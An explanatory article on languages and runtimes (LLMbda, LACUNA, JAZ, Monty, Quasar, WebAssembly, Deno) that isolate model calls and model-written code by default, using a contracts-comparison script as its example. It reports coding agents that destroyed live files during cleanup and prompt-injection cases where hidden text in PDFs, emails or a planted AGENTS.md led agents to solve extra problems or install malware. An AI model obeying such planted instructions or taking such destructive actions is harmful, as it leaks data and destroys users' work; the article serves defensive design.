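# Programming languages that isolate model calls, file writes and external commands by default

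## Why a script that calls a model needs a boundary

A language model takes in text and produces text. A growing number of programs send input to a model and act on its answer by writing files, sending requests or running commands. A *model call* is the operation that sends the input and returns the answer, as text, data or code. A program is an *agent* when a model's answers decide which actions it takes next. Some agents choose from a set of ready-made tools. Others have the model write a piece of code, called a *code action*, and run whatever it returns.

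Most programming languages treat a model call like any other function call, and they run code that a model just wrote with the same powers as code that a programmer wrote and reviewed. In a smaller group of languages and runtimes, a program starts with no access to files, the network, other programs or a model, and someone has to grant any access it needs. The *host*, the program and machine that run the isolated code, carries out the operations those grants allow and refuses the rest.

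### The contracts script

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must compare confidential contracts and summarise what changed without leaking their content. A script for that job, in ordinary Python with a code action added, might look like the one below. `modelclient` stands for any package that calls a hosted model, and `exec` runs a string as Python code.

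```python
from pathlib import Path
import modelclient                                                # 1

TASK = """Summarise what changed between versions of these contracts.
Also return Python code that prints a table of the changed clauses."""

texts = [p.read_text() for p in Path("contracts").glob("*.txt")]  # 2
answer = modelclient.ask(TASK, texts)                             # 3
Path("summary.md").write_text(answer.summary)                     # 4
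exec(answer.code)                                                 # 5
```

The job needs very little. The process has a great deal more.

| Line | What the job needs | What the process can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1, load the library | a connection to one model provider | run the library's start-up code with all the user's powers, including reading private keys and opening connections |
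| 2, read the contracts | the text files in one folder | read any file the user can read; a link inside the folder can lead anywhere on the disk |
| 3, call the model | one request carrying these texts | send any text to any address, any number of times, at the user's expense |
| 4, write the summary | one file | overwrite any file the user can change; if `summary.md` is a link, the text lands on the link's target |
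| 5, run the code action | the texts and a place to print | all of the above, and also delete files, install software, start other programs and call the model again |

The right-hand column follows from *ambient authority*, which is power that any code in a process can use without being explicitly given it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix function `open()`. The caller presents no credentials with the request, which either succeeds or fails.

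This problem was known long before anyone ran a model's code. Miller (2006) illustrated it with the card game Solitaire in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining untrusted programs. Solitaire needs only some memory, a window, the user's clicks and one file for the score. On a conventional system, it can also search the user's email and delete any file the user can delete. Miller grants that it probably never will unless an attacker exploits a bug to take control of it. An attacker needs no bug to take control of the contracts script, because line 5 hands control to whatever shaped the model's answer.

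### The call and the action

Two operations need a boundary, and a boundary around one does nothing for the other.

By the time the model call on line 3 returns, it has sent the full text of every contract to the provider's machines, and no later check can bring it back. The call costs money, which matters once a loop or a code action can repeat it. It also brings text into the script. Contracts come from counterparties, so people outside the company wrote part of the model's input and may have influenced the answer. Libraries for typed model calls can check that the answer has a certain shape, such as a summary string and a code string, but those strings can still contain anything.

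Using the model's answer creates risks separate from those of calling the model. On line 4 the programmer fixed the destination and the model supplies only the content, but on line 5 the model supplies everything. Line 5 could therefore erase the contracts folder even if the model ran free of charge on the company's own machine. The script would also have sent the contracts outside the company even if it had stopped after line 3 and discarded the answer.

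### Where the harm comes from

A model can simply make a mistake. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a collection of programs, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. While rebuilding a test folder, the agent wrote and ran a cleanup script. The folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Another TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, adds that the script had a safeguard against deleting linked folders, but it covered only the top level. Both articles rely on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

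A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory in a similar way. Claude was testing a check against dangerous deletions, and the check correctly flagged the home directory. The test's cleanup step then reused the variable name and deleted that directory, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In both cases the model wrote both the protection and the deletion, and one mistake defeated the protection.

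*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that causes the model to follow an outside attacker's instructions. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration. Howard's team gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem. A contract can contain a hidden sentence in the same way.

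Attackers already hide instructions to models in business documents. The security firm Barracuda described an invoice email whose hidden text told a summarising assistant to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Such attacks can do more harm when the program runs commands. The firm Forever Security found a planted file on a customer's machine named AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents treat as a source of instructions. The text told the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm reproduced the attack on both Codex and Claude Code, as TechRadar reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. In their paper, Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, which holds authority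 from several sources and is manipulated into misusing it.

A *hostile model* works against its user even when nothing in the documents prompts it to, because its training went wrong or someone tampered with it. Odersky and colleagues design for this case by trusting the compiler, the runtime and their own library, while assuming that the cloud-hosted model may cooperate fully with an attacker. This assumption is harsh but useful, because it rules out every defence that relies on asking the model to behave. A boundary that holds against a model trying to get past it will also hold against one that crosses it by mistake.

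### What a language can bound

A language can bound what an action reaches. It cannot make the answer right.

*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) defines a tiny language in which a program can print only by calling a method on a special value, `out`. It then proves that code with no reference to `out` produces no output, whatever else it contains. The theorem covers all code in the language, so the limit holds whether the code comes from a slip, an injected instruction or deliberate sabotage. However, controlling what code can access cannot force it to return a particular value.

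For the contracts script, a runtime can therefore stop the code action from accessing the disk but not from printing a wrong table. The summary is even less protected, because if a hidden sentence causes the model to leave out a price increase, line 4 writes the false summary to exactly the file the programmer intended. Odersky and colleagues concede that hostile text may still influence the agent in their own system, which blocks the agent from then acting outside its permissions.

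The bound also depends on how narrow the grant is. A runtime that let the cleanup script delete only inside the test folder, and that resolved junctions before checking each path, would have blocked the deletion of the 48,218 files. A grant covering the whole project would have allowed every deletion. Grants that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it away in another. *Information-flow control* deals with where data, and anything computed from it, may go, and it needs separate mechanisms.

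### Six terms

An *effect* is anything a computation does beyond returning a value. `len(text)` has no effect, while `write_text` changes the disk. A model call has an effect even if the caller only wants a string back, because it sends text off the machine and costs money.

A *pure function*, such as `def count(t): return t.count("shall")`, has no effects. If `t` is the text of a contract, an attacker who controls the contract can change only the number the function returns.

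An *effect type* is the part of a function's type that lists the effects it may have. One could write `count : str -> int` but `summarise : str -> str ! {model}`, where `! {model}` means that the function may call a model. The idea goes back to Lucassen's MIT thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), which gives every expression a type for the value it may return and an effect for what it may do while it runs. Lucassen wanted to mix functional and imperative code and help compilers optimise it, not to improve security. In the system that Leijen (2013) describes for the language Koka, an expression that type-checks without the label `exn` will never throw an unhandled exception. If `model` works the same way, a function without that label never calls a model.

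A *handler* is code that receives a requested effect and decides whether to perform it, simulate it or refuse it. In Leroy's textbook chapter *Effect handlers for user-defined effects*, an example function requests `Print` three times, with "a", "b" and "c". One handler prints the letters on the terminal, while another collects them in a string and prints nothing. With no handler, the program stops at the first request. Plotkin and Pretnar's *Handlers of Algebraic Effects* (2009) supplied the theory by extending the treatment of exceptions to other effects, including interactive input and output. Their 2013 journal version explains that a computation either returns a value or performs an operation whose outcome determines how the computation continues. Because the handler supplies that outcome, it can also withhold it.

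A *capability* is an unforgeable program value that code needs in order to perform a given effect on a given resource. `open("summary.md", "w")` names a file and relies on ambient authority; `out.write(summary)` works only for code that somebody gave `out`. Miller shows the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names, so it needs power over any file the user might name. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files that the shell has already opened, and needs nothing more. (Under Unix both run with all the user's power regardless.)

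The term "capability" comes from Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), as Levy's history notes in the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a supervisor for computers shared by several people. Each computation would have a list of capabilities, and each capability would point to an object and state the permitted actions, such as reading a memory segment but not writing to it. Miller's thesis applied the principle to a programming language, E, in which an object can affect the world outside itself only by sending messages to objects it already has references to.

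*Default isolation* means that code starts with no access to anything outside it, so someone must grant each access. If Python had a notation for this, line 5 could read `run(answer.code, inputs=[texts], grants=[print])`. The code would then be unable to open a file, even without a rule forbidding it. Dennis and Van Horn already held this principle in 1966. They wanted the system to deny a computation access to any object it was not authorised to use.

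### The operating-system argument

Dennis and Van Horn were writing about operating systems. In August 2025, Barke, Durak, Grossman and colleagues compared programs built on models to operating systems in an essay on the blog of SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the computing society ACM. Early chatbots, they write, needed little more than a loop that passed text to a model and back. The software around a model now fetches files, calls tools and keeps histories, so it needs security, isolation, extensibility and portability, as an operating system does. Before a model receives a file as context, for example, something has to check whether the model is allowed to see it.

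One proposal is a standard virtual machine that sits between the model and everything else, with instructions for calling the model, calling a tool and asking the user for input. If a user asks to book a flight, for example, the machine forwards the request to the model, which responds with a request to call the booking tool. The machine calls the tool only if it is on a list of allowed tools. The precedent is the Java Virtual Machine, whose built-in checks let people run programs that arrived over a network. A common interface would let developers swap one model for another, and it would put permission checks and audit logs in one place.

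The essay calls for a specification, and Barke and colleagues acknowledge the gaps. Developers would have to train models on the interface, and a model denied access to one item might still reconstruct it from others it is allowed to read.

Checking a tool's name against a list, as the machine does in the flight example, would not be enough for the contracts script. Line 5 would be a single entry, "run Python", and allowing it would allow everything in the last row of the table. Barke and colleagues also want limits on the arguments of each call, but here the argument is itself a program. Limiting it means controlling what each operation inside the program can reach, and that control belongs in the language the model writes the program in.

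## What a model call does inside a running program

A language can limit an operation only after its designers have determined what the operation does. `write_text` is easy to describe, but `modelclient.ask`, on line 3 of the contracts script, is harder because two identical calls can return different answers, an earlier call can change the answer to a later one, and the answer may be a program.

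*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines exactly what a model call does in LLMbda, a very small language that extends the lambda calculus. Programs in the lambda calculus can only define and apply functions, and its full definition takes a few lines, so it is easy to see what a model call adds. Garby and colleagues also wrote an interpreter for LLMbda in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved a theorem about where secret and untrusted data can flow.

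### Prompt, fork and clear

A running LLMbda program carries one conversation with it, which is a list of the messages it has sent to the model and received back. Three operations use that list:

- `@e` evaluates the expression `e`, sends the result as the next prompt and returns the model's answer. Both messages stay in the conversation.
- `fork e` saves the conversation, evaluates `e` and then restores the saved copy. Only the value of `e` survives.
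- `clear` empties the conversation.

One example program extracts postcodes from addresses. Its first prompt explains the format of British postcodes at length. The program then forks three times, each time with a short prompt containing one address. Each fork inherits the explanation but not the other two addresses.

A fork that begins with `clear` inherits nothing. Garby and colleagues package this combination as a function, `quarantine`, for reading text that an attacker may have written. In the contracts script, `quarantine` would let the model read each contract in a separate conversation, so a hidden sentence in one contract could not affect how the model reads the next. The sentence could still affect the summary of its own contract, because the fork returns that summary.

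### The evaluation rule

The paper builds `@` from two smaller operations, one that sends a prompt and one that receives an answer. Joined together, and without the security labels that both of them carry, their rules look like this:

```
C, e  ⇓  c, v  ▷ w₁                       evaluate the prompt
p = serialise(v)                          turn it into text
weight(c ++ p)(r) = q,  with q > 0        the model answers r
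c ++ p ++ r, parse(r)  ⇓  C′, V  ▷ w₂     read the answer and evaluate it
─────────────────────────────────────
C, @e  ⇓  C′, V  ▷ w₁ · q · w₂
```

If the four lines above the bar hold, so does the line below it. The sign `⇓` means "evaluates to", `▷` introduces the probability of that result, and `++` appends a message to a conversation. The right-hand column of the table traces a program that sends a question about a single contract.

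| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `C` | the conversation before the call | empty |
| `e` | the expression that produces the prompt | `"Has the price changed? " + text` |
| `c`, `v` | the conversation and the value once `e` has been evaluated | still empty; the question followed by the contract |
| `p` | that value as text for the model | the same string |
| `r` | the model's answer | `{changed: true}` |
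| `q` | the probability of `r`, given the whole conversation so far | say 0.8 |
| `parse(r)` | the answer read as an LLMbda expression | `[true, {changed: true}]`, where the first `true` means that the answer parsed |
| `C′`, `V` | the conversation and the value at the end | the question and the answer; the parsed answer |
| `w₁`, `w₂` | the probability of any other model answers needed along the way | 1 and 1, because there were none |

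The fourth line of the rule evaluates the model's answer as LLMbda code, so a model call returns data and code in the same way. If the answer is a function, evaluation leaves it unchanged, and its body does not run until the program applies it to an argument.

If the answer does not parse, the program receives `false` and an error message. It can send that message back as the next prompt so the model can try again. When Garby and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a factorial function this way, the third attempt parsed. But parsing checks only the grammar, and the function as printed cannot compute a factorial by itself because it takes the function it should call recursively as an argument.

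### The conversation as hidden state

The model's answer depends on `c ++ p`, but the call contains only the expression that produces `p`. The conversation, `c`, does not appear in the program text. Garby and colleagues deliberately left out any way for an LLMbda program to store a conversation in a variable or look inside one.

An example from LLMbda shows how information can travel through the conversation with a model. The program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret variable is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. The answer could reveal the secret, but a reviewer who traced only the variables would miss this because no variable connects the secret to the last question. LLMbda prevents the leak by giving the conversation its own security label, and the interpreter stops the program with an error when the program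 tries to send the second prompt.

The contracts script would have the same weakness if `modelclient` kept one conversation open between calls. When the script asked about the second contract, the model would also receive the first contract, including any instruction hidden in it.

### The same prompt, a different answer

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, assumed that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same conversation always produces the same next answer. This keeps the theory simple, but models usually pick at random among likely answers. The current version instead uses `weight`, which gives every possible answer a probability that depends on the conversation.

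The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the model's answers. Suppose the model reports a price change with probability 0.8. The program then calls the model again to check whether the change exceeds 5%, and given the conversation so far, the output is yes with probability 0.5. A run with both answers has probability 0.4. The meaning of a program is the probability of each possible ending, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that lead to it. The probabilities of the endings can sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that the program never finishes.

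The interpreter is still deterministic once the model's answers are fixed. Garby and colleagues imagine a table, drawn at random before the run, that contains an answer for every call the program could make. They prove that running the interpreter on randomly drawn tables produces exactly the probabilities that the rules predict. In a live run, the interpreter sends a request to a real model instead of looking up an entry. Applying the theorem to a live run therefore assumes that the model's answers are independent draws from the probabilities in `weight`. A provider that switched to another model halfway through a run would break that assumption.

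### A typed call that returns code

LLMbda has no types, so it accepts any answer that parses. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, demand more of an answer before they run it. Their system adds one function to Scala, a language whose compiler checks types before a program starts:

```scala
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

`task` is a request in plain language, and `T` is the type of value the program needs back. `agent[Int]("count the changed clauses")` must produce an integer. Programmers can usually leave `T` out, because the compiler infers it from the surrounding code. A call goes through these steps:

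1. When the compiler first processes the program, it rewrites the call to collect three things: the variables in scope with their current values, the expected type as text, and the surrounding source code with a placeholder where the call stood.
2. When execution reaches the call, the library sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding source, and the names and types of the available variables.
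3. The model writes Scala code, which can be a single expression or many statements with loops, helper functions and further `agent` calls.
4. The library splices this code into the surrounding source at the placeholder.
5. A fresh run of the same compiler, with the same settings, checks the result as if a programmer had typed the code there.
6. If the code compiles, the program loads it and runs it, and the call returns its value. If not, the library adds the compiler's errors to the prompt and asks the model again.

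After a set number of failed attempts, the call throws an exception containing the last errors. A variant called `agentSafe` returns the failure as an ordinary value instead.

Scala's compiler normally discards the names of local variables before the program runs, so Zhao and colleagues had to change the compiler to preserve them. Python doesn't need this first step, because a running Python program can look up its variables by name.

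The second step helps protect confidential data. The model receives the variable's name, `texts`, and its type, a list of strings. This is enough for it to write code that compares the contracts without receiving their text. That protection disappears if the programmer pastes a contract into the task or the generated code passes one to a nested `agent` call.

### The bank balance

Checking the code before running any of it has a useful consequence, which Zhao and colleagues illustrate with a bank balance. In slightly adapted form:

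```scala
var balance: Int = 100
val left: Int = agent("take 50 off the balance and return what is left")

// the model's code:
//   balance -= 50
//   s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first statement is fine, but the second produces a string where the program needs an integer. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the subtraction never happens. The balance is still 100, and the model can try again from there.

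A comparable mistake in Python's `exec` turns out differently:

```python
balance = 100
exec('''
balance -= 50
left = "remaining: " + balance
''')
```

Python parses the whole string first, so a missing bracket would have prevented any of the code from running. But it raises the error for adding a number to a string only when it reaches the last line. By then the balance is 50. If the program catches the error and requests a corrected version from the model, the new code subtracts another 50 and leaves the account empty.

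The guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects. Accepted code does not run as a transaction, so its changes are not undone if it fails. For example, a snippet that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then divides by zero compiles, fails while running and leaves the balance at 50. Changes that outer code makes before an inner `agent` call also remain if the model never writes acceptable code for that call.

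Zhao and colleagues tested the checking separately from any model, with about 400 cases that they wrote for the Scala compiler's own test suite. Each case combines host code with a snippet. Correct snippets must compile and return the expected value. The others contain mistakes that agents commonly make, and the compiler must reject them before they run. For example, LACUNA can catch a reference to a variable that does not exist, or a missing value where the program needs a string. All the cases pass, which is good evidence that splicing and recompiling work as designed, since every case goes through the real compiler. But the tests don't measure how often a model makes such mistakes, or prove that the compiler catches all of them.

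The approach does not depend on Scala. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also requires model-written programs to type-check against the developer's surrounding code before they run, and its implementation uses Haskell.

### The smallest possible model call

LACUNA relies on a modified compiler. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest model call that could be added to any Turing-complete language (one that can express every computation). They call it `invoke`.

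Their derivation, which they call informal, starts from the usual model call, which takes a string and returns a string. This can't be the general form because some languages, such as the lambda calculus, have no strings. But programs in every language are text, so a model can read expressions in a language and write a new expression in the same language. If the new expression can refer to the inputs by name, the call becomes a function whose body the model writes on each call.

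The formal definition adds one piece of syntax and one rule:

```
σ = [x₁ := v₁, …, xₖ := vₖ]
─────────────────────────────────────────────
invoke σ  →  (λx₁ … xₖ. π(LM⟨σ⟩)) v₁ … vₖ
```

Here `σ` is the list of named inputs, such as a task and the contract texts. `⟨σ⟩` summarizes these inputs for the prompt. For example, it might show a large table only as "1000-row DataFrame". `LM` is the model, and `π` extracts the code from its reply. The `λ` turns that code into a function with the inputs as its parameters, and the program immediately applies the function to the values `v₁` to `vₖ`.

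`invoke` gives the model only the call's inputs, unlike `@` in LLMbda, which keeps a hidden conversation. If a later call needs the history of an earlier one, the program has to pass it as another input. JAZ, the Python framework that Li and colleagues built around `invoke`, runs the model in a loop and stores the loop's history in a variable, which the model's code can search, shorten or pass to another call.

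Keeping the prompt and history in the program's variables helped JAZ on StuLife, a benchmark of 1,284 tasks that simulate a student's semester. Of the graded tasks, 207 depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. With GPT-5.4 nano as the model, JAZ passed 69.9% of these, while a version that kept the prompt and history out of the variables passed 32.0%. In one JAZ run, the agent reached an exam question about a lecture from 497 tasks earlier. It had handed its work to a fresh call 69 times by then, but it found the lecture by searching the stored history. Agents without those variables had to copy their instructions at every handover, and had lost them after dozens of handovers.

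A complete history also preserves anything an attacker put into it. But the program can filter that history, whereas an LLMbda program can only keep, fork or clear the conversation.

`invoke` has a minimal definition, but it gives the model a great deal of power. Every call runs whatever code the model returns. Even a request for a one-line summary produces a program that returns a string. This removes the difference between line 3 of the contracts script, which asks the model for something, and line 5, which runs its code. JAZ can require a particular return type, but it checks the returned value only after the code has run.

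### What a result type leaves open

When a LACUNA call with the type `Int` returns, the result is an integer, so the rest of the program never has to handle a string such as a refusal message from the model. More detailed types constrain the result further. If the type is a record with a person's name, year of birth and field of work, the model's code cannot leave out the year.

A model's answer can have the right type and still be wrong. A model asked for the prime numbers in a list can return 4 and 6, and the compiler will accept them as a list of integers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the retry loop does not help with such mistakes, because only a compiler error triggers it. They suggest types that also specify properties of the value, such as an upper limit on a number, but leave this to future work.

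The result type also places no limit on what the code does before it returns. Suppose the program asks for the number of changed clauses, and the model writes:

```scala
java.nio.file.Files.delete(java.nio.file.Path.of("contracts/a.txt"))
3
```

The snippet has the requested type, `Int`, so it compiles under LACUNA's ordinary type checks. When it runs, it deletes a contract and returns 3, which may be the correct number. A programmer can hide local variables from the model's code by putting the `agent` call in a separate function, but the code can still refer to Java's standard library, as any Scala code can.

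LACUNA has an optional second check for this, which relies on types to track which resources code may use. A simpler remedy is to run the model's code in an interpreter that has no `Files.delete` unless the host supplies one.

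## Runtimes that start with no access

Monty is an interpreter of this kind. Pydantic, the company behind a widely used Python library for validating data, wrote it in Rust to run Python code that a model produced and nobody reviewed. With Monty, line 5 of the contracts script, `exec(answer.code)`, becomes:

```python
import pydantic_monty

with pydantic_monty.Monty() as workers, workers.checkout() as sandbox:
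    sandbox.feed_run(answer.code, inputs={"texts": texts})
```

The code action gets the contract texts and can print. It can't reach a file, an environment variable, the network or another program.

### What Monty leaves out

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, contains functions that open files and start programs. Monty is a new interpreter without them. It translates Python source into its own simple instructions, called bytecode, none of which act on the host. Pydantic's *Security Model* states that "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM". Code running in Monty therefore has no ambient authority.

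Suppose the model's code contains `open("contracts/a.txt", "w")`, which in ordinary Python would empty a contract:

1. Monty reaches the call, stops, and sends the host a description of the operation it wants.
2. The host checks whether the programmer has mounted a folder that covers this path, or supplied a function that answers file requests.
3. Here the programmer has done neither, so the call fails and the contract stays as it was.

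Requests for environment variables take the same route. Monty also runs in a separate worker process that starts with an empty environment, so the host's passwords and keys are not in its memory. `import subprocess` fails unless the host provides a module with that name or makes a Python file with that name readable. Monty would run such a file under the same restrictions as other code. It also supports `exec`, because the code that `exec` runs has no more access than the code that called it.

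By default, code in Monty can still read the clock and get random numbers from the operating system. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because it lets code measure how long things take. A host can freeze the clock at a fixed time.

Monty also lacks parts of Python that have nothing to do with access. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists `yield`, `del`, the `@property` decorator, user-defined exception classes and all third-party packages among the missing features. Modules such as `socket`, `subprocess` and `ctypes` are absent by design, while others, such as `enum` and `string`, are probably just unfinished. Monty rejects a snippet containing `yield` or `del` before running any of it, so if the bank-balance snippet from the previous section had ended with a `del`, the balance would still be 100.

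In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, the developer Willison (2026) saw little harm in Monty supporting only a small subset of Python, because a model that reads an error message about a missing feature can write the code another way.

### Calls that pause the program

Suppose the code action should also sort the changed clauses by topic, which is a job for a model. Monty has no model call of its own, so the host has to lend it one:

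```python
def topic(clause: str) -> str:
    return modelclient.ask("Name the topic of this clause.", clause).text

sandbox.feed_run(answer.code, inputs={"texts": texts},
                 external_lookup={"topic": topic})
```

Pydantic's *Host Functions* explains what happens when the model's code uses `topic`. The code never defined that name, so Monty pauses and the host looks it up in `external_lookup`. When the code calls the function, Monty passes the function's name and arguments to the host and waits. The host runs the real `topic` in its own process, with its usual access, and returns the result. The code in Monty receives only a string, never the connection to the model provider or the API key. If the code uses a name that the host did not supply, it gets Python's ordinary `NameError`.

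A host can also handle the pauses one at a time by calling `feed_start` instead of `feed_run`. It then receives each request as an object with a function name and arguments, and can log it, run it, answer with a made-up value or raise an error. This makes the host a handler in the sense used in the first section. Model calls and file writes both arrive as requests that have no effect until the host acts on them.

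### Limits and snapshots

Code with no access can still loop forever or fill the memory. Monty can limit time and memory, but Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* notes that both limits are off until the programmer sets them. With a memory limit set, `'x' * 10**12` fails before Monty tries to allocate the space. The time limit counts only the time Monty spends executing, so waiting for a slow model call does not count toward it. A separate limit caps the number of pauses, and therefore the number of model calls a loop can make at the user's expense.

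In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the May release and reported that the limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised. Pydantic advises discarding a session after a limit stops it, because later code may run on corrupted memory.

When the program pauses, the host can save its whole state as a *snapshot*, usually a few kilobytes. The host can then shut the worker down and resume the program the next day on another machine, for example after a person has approved the request. It can also restore one snapshot several times to try different continuations.

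If the host saves a snapshot while still answering a call, the restored program makes that call again, so a payment could go out twice. Monty also does not check who produced a snapshot. A tampered snapshot could carry looser limits or request host functions that the original code never called, so Pydantic tells hosts to sign any snapshot that passes through untrusted storage.

### Start-up times and status

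Pydantic measured how long it takes to get a fresh sandbox and run `1 + 1`, and then how long ten more commands take. These are the maker's own figures, mostly from one Apple laptop in September 2026, and Pydantic names the script that produced them.

| Sandbox | Fresh sandbox | Ten more commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, worker already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Monty, starting the worker too | 5 ms | 0.4 ms |
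| CPython compiled to WebAssembly | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Hosted sandbox service (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide (CPython for browsers) in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The first row favours Monty because every other product had to start from nothing. The second row is the fairer comparison, and there Monty starts about 40 times faster than the container. The last column also favours Monty because Monty keeps its variables between commands, while for the others the script reran all the earlier commands each time.

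How much this speed matters depends on the program. In a weather example that Pydantic published in early 2026, an agent using Monty took 9.1 seconds, so starting a container would have added about 2%. The difference matters more in a service that opens a new sandbox for every request.

At that time, Monty's interpreter ran inside the host's process. This let it start in 0.004 ms, according to Pydantic, but a crash in the interpreter would also have taken down the host. Pydantic has since moved execution into worker processes, which takes most of a millisecond but keeps an interpreter crash from reaching the host.

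Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* was still labelled "Experimental" in August 2026. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and classifies it as "Production/Stable". Before that release, it held a public contest to break out of the sandbox. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, the first round was won in under 48 hours through a memory-handling bug, and nobody escaped in the second. A third round, with a bounty of up to $20,000, ran in August.

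The bug matters because the claim that the capability "does not exist" is true only of the bytecode. The worker process running the bytecode is an ordinary program with the user's permissions, and code that corrupts the process's memory may gain those permissions.

### Quasar's two kinds of rule

Monty runs Python in the usual order and stops at each ordinary call to the host. *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a language that separates *internal code* from *external calls*. Internal code covers variables, conditions and loops, and has no effects. All effects, including printing and calling a model, happen through external calls. Models write a subset of Python, which a compiler translates into Quasar.

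In the paper's example, a code action answers the question "Is there an alcoholic drink in this image?" Slightly shortened, the code is:

```python
found = False
for patch in image.find("drink"):
    if patch.simple_query("Is it alcoholic?") == "yes":
        found = True
return found
```

`find` runs an object detector, which returns the parts of the image that show a drink. `simple_query` sends a question about one of those parts to another model. Both are external calls, and everything else is internal code.

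Quasar runs a program by rewriting its text until only the result is left:

| Step | What happens | The program afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find("drink")` has all its arguments, so Quasar starts it in a separate thread | unchanged, with one call pending |
| 2 | the detector returns two patches, and the external rule puts them in place of the call | `for patch in [patch1, patch2]: …` |
| 3 | an internal rule unrolls the loop | one `if` for `patch1` and one for `patch2` |
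| 4 | both queries now have all their arguments, so Quasar starts both at once | unchanged, with two calls pending |
| 5 | the answers are "no" and "yes", and the external rule puts them in | `if "no" == "yes": …` and `if "yes" == "yes": …` |
| 6 | internal rules work out the comparisons and conditions | `return True` |

The full definition in the paper's appendix splits the external rule into one rule that starts a call and one that inserts its result. Slightly simplified, they are:

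```
the argument x has the value v        S = spawn(f, v)
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────
T[y ← f x], E      →   T[y ← ?S], E ∪ {(S, ∅)}      start

T[y ← ?S], E ∪ {(S, r)}   →   T[y ← r], E           insert
```

`T[…]` is a program that contains the statement in brackets, and `E` is the set of calls in progress. The first rule starts the function `f` on the value `v`, replaces the call with the placeholder `?S`, and records that the call has no result yet (`∅`). When a result `r` arrives, the second rule replaces the placeholder with it.

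The other five rules are internal and change only the program text. One renames a variable, one picks an item out of a tuple, two handle true and false conditions, and one unrolls loops. A reader has to check seven short rules to confirm that nothing else can cause an effect.

The internal rules can run in any order and still give the same result, because a Quasar variable never changes once it has a value. The compiler therefore has to rewrite Python code that updates variables. In the example, it turns the loop into an operation that passes the current value of `found` from one patch to the next.

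This freedom lets both queries run at the same time, and lets Quasar collect waiting calls and ask a person about them all at once. It can cause problems when calls affect each other outside the program. A call that writes a file and a call that reads it back may share no variable, so the rules above could start them in either order. Quasar's design includes labels on external calls to mark such dependencies.

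The external functions are ordinary Python, and Quasar can treat any Python library as a set of them. If the host offers a function that deletes files, Quasar will start it under the same rules as `find`.

### WebAssembly imports

WebAssembly draws the same line at a lower level. It is a compact instruction format that compilers for many languages can produce and that browsers and servers can run. Its instructions do arithmetic, use the module's own memory and call functions, and none of them opens a file. A module that needs anything else has to *import* a function from the host:

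```
(module
  (import "host" "print" (func $print (param i32 i32)))
  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (data (i32.const 0) "3 clauses changed")
  (func (export "run")
    (call $print (i32.const 0) (i32.const 17))))
```

Printing is the only thing this module can do outside itself. The two numbers in the call give the position and length of the text in the module's memory. If the host supplies no `print`, the module does not load, whereas in Monty a missing function causes an error only when the code reaches it. A WebAssembly host can also read the list of imports before it runs anything.

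That advantage shrinks when the module is a whole Python interpreter, because its imports list everything that any Python script might need, regardless of what the model's script does. CPython's WebAssembly version uses WASI, a standard set of imports for files, clocks and similar services. A script running on it can access only the folders and environment variables that the host has provided, and it cannot open a network connection or start another program.

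Imports can also grant nearly full access. Pyodide, another WebAssembly build of CPython, lets Python code run any JavaScript in the surrounding runtime. Pydantic, which has a competing product, rates Pyodide's security as poor on a server, where only Deno limits what that JavaScript can access.

### Permission flags at launch

Deno is a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript. A script it runs can't read files, use the network or start programs unless the user grants access, usually with a command-line flag such as `--allow-read=contracts`.

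The flags apply to the whole process, but the contracts script needs different permissions for different lines. A JavaScript version would need permission to read the contracts folder and connect to the model provider. If it ran the code action in the same process, that code could do both too. To give line 5 less access than line 3, the programmer would have to run line 5 separately, with fewer permissions.

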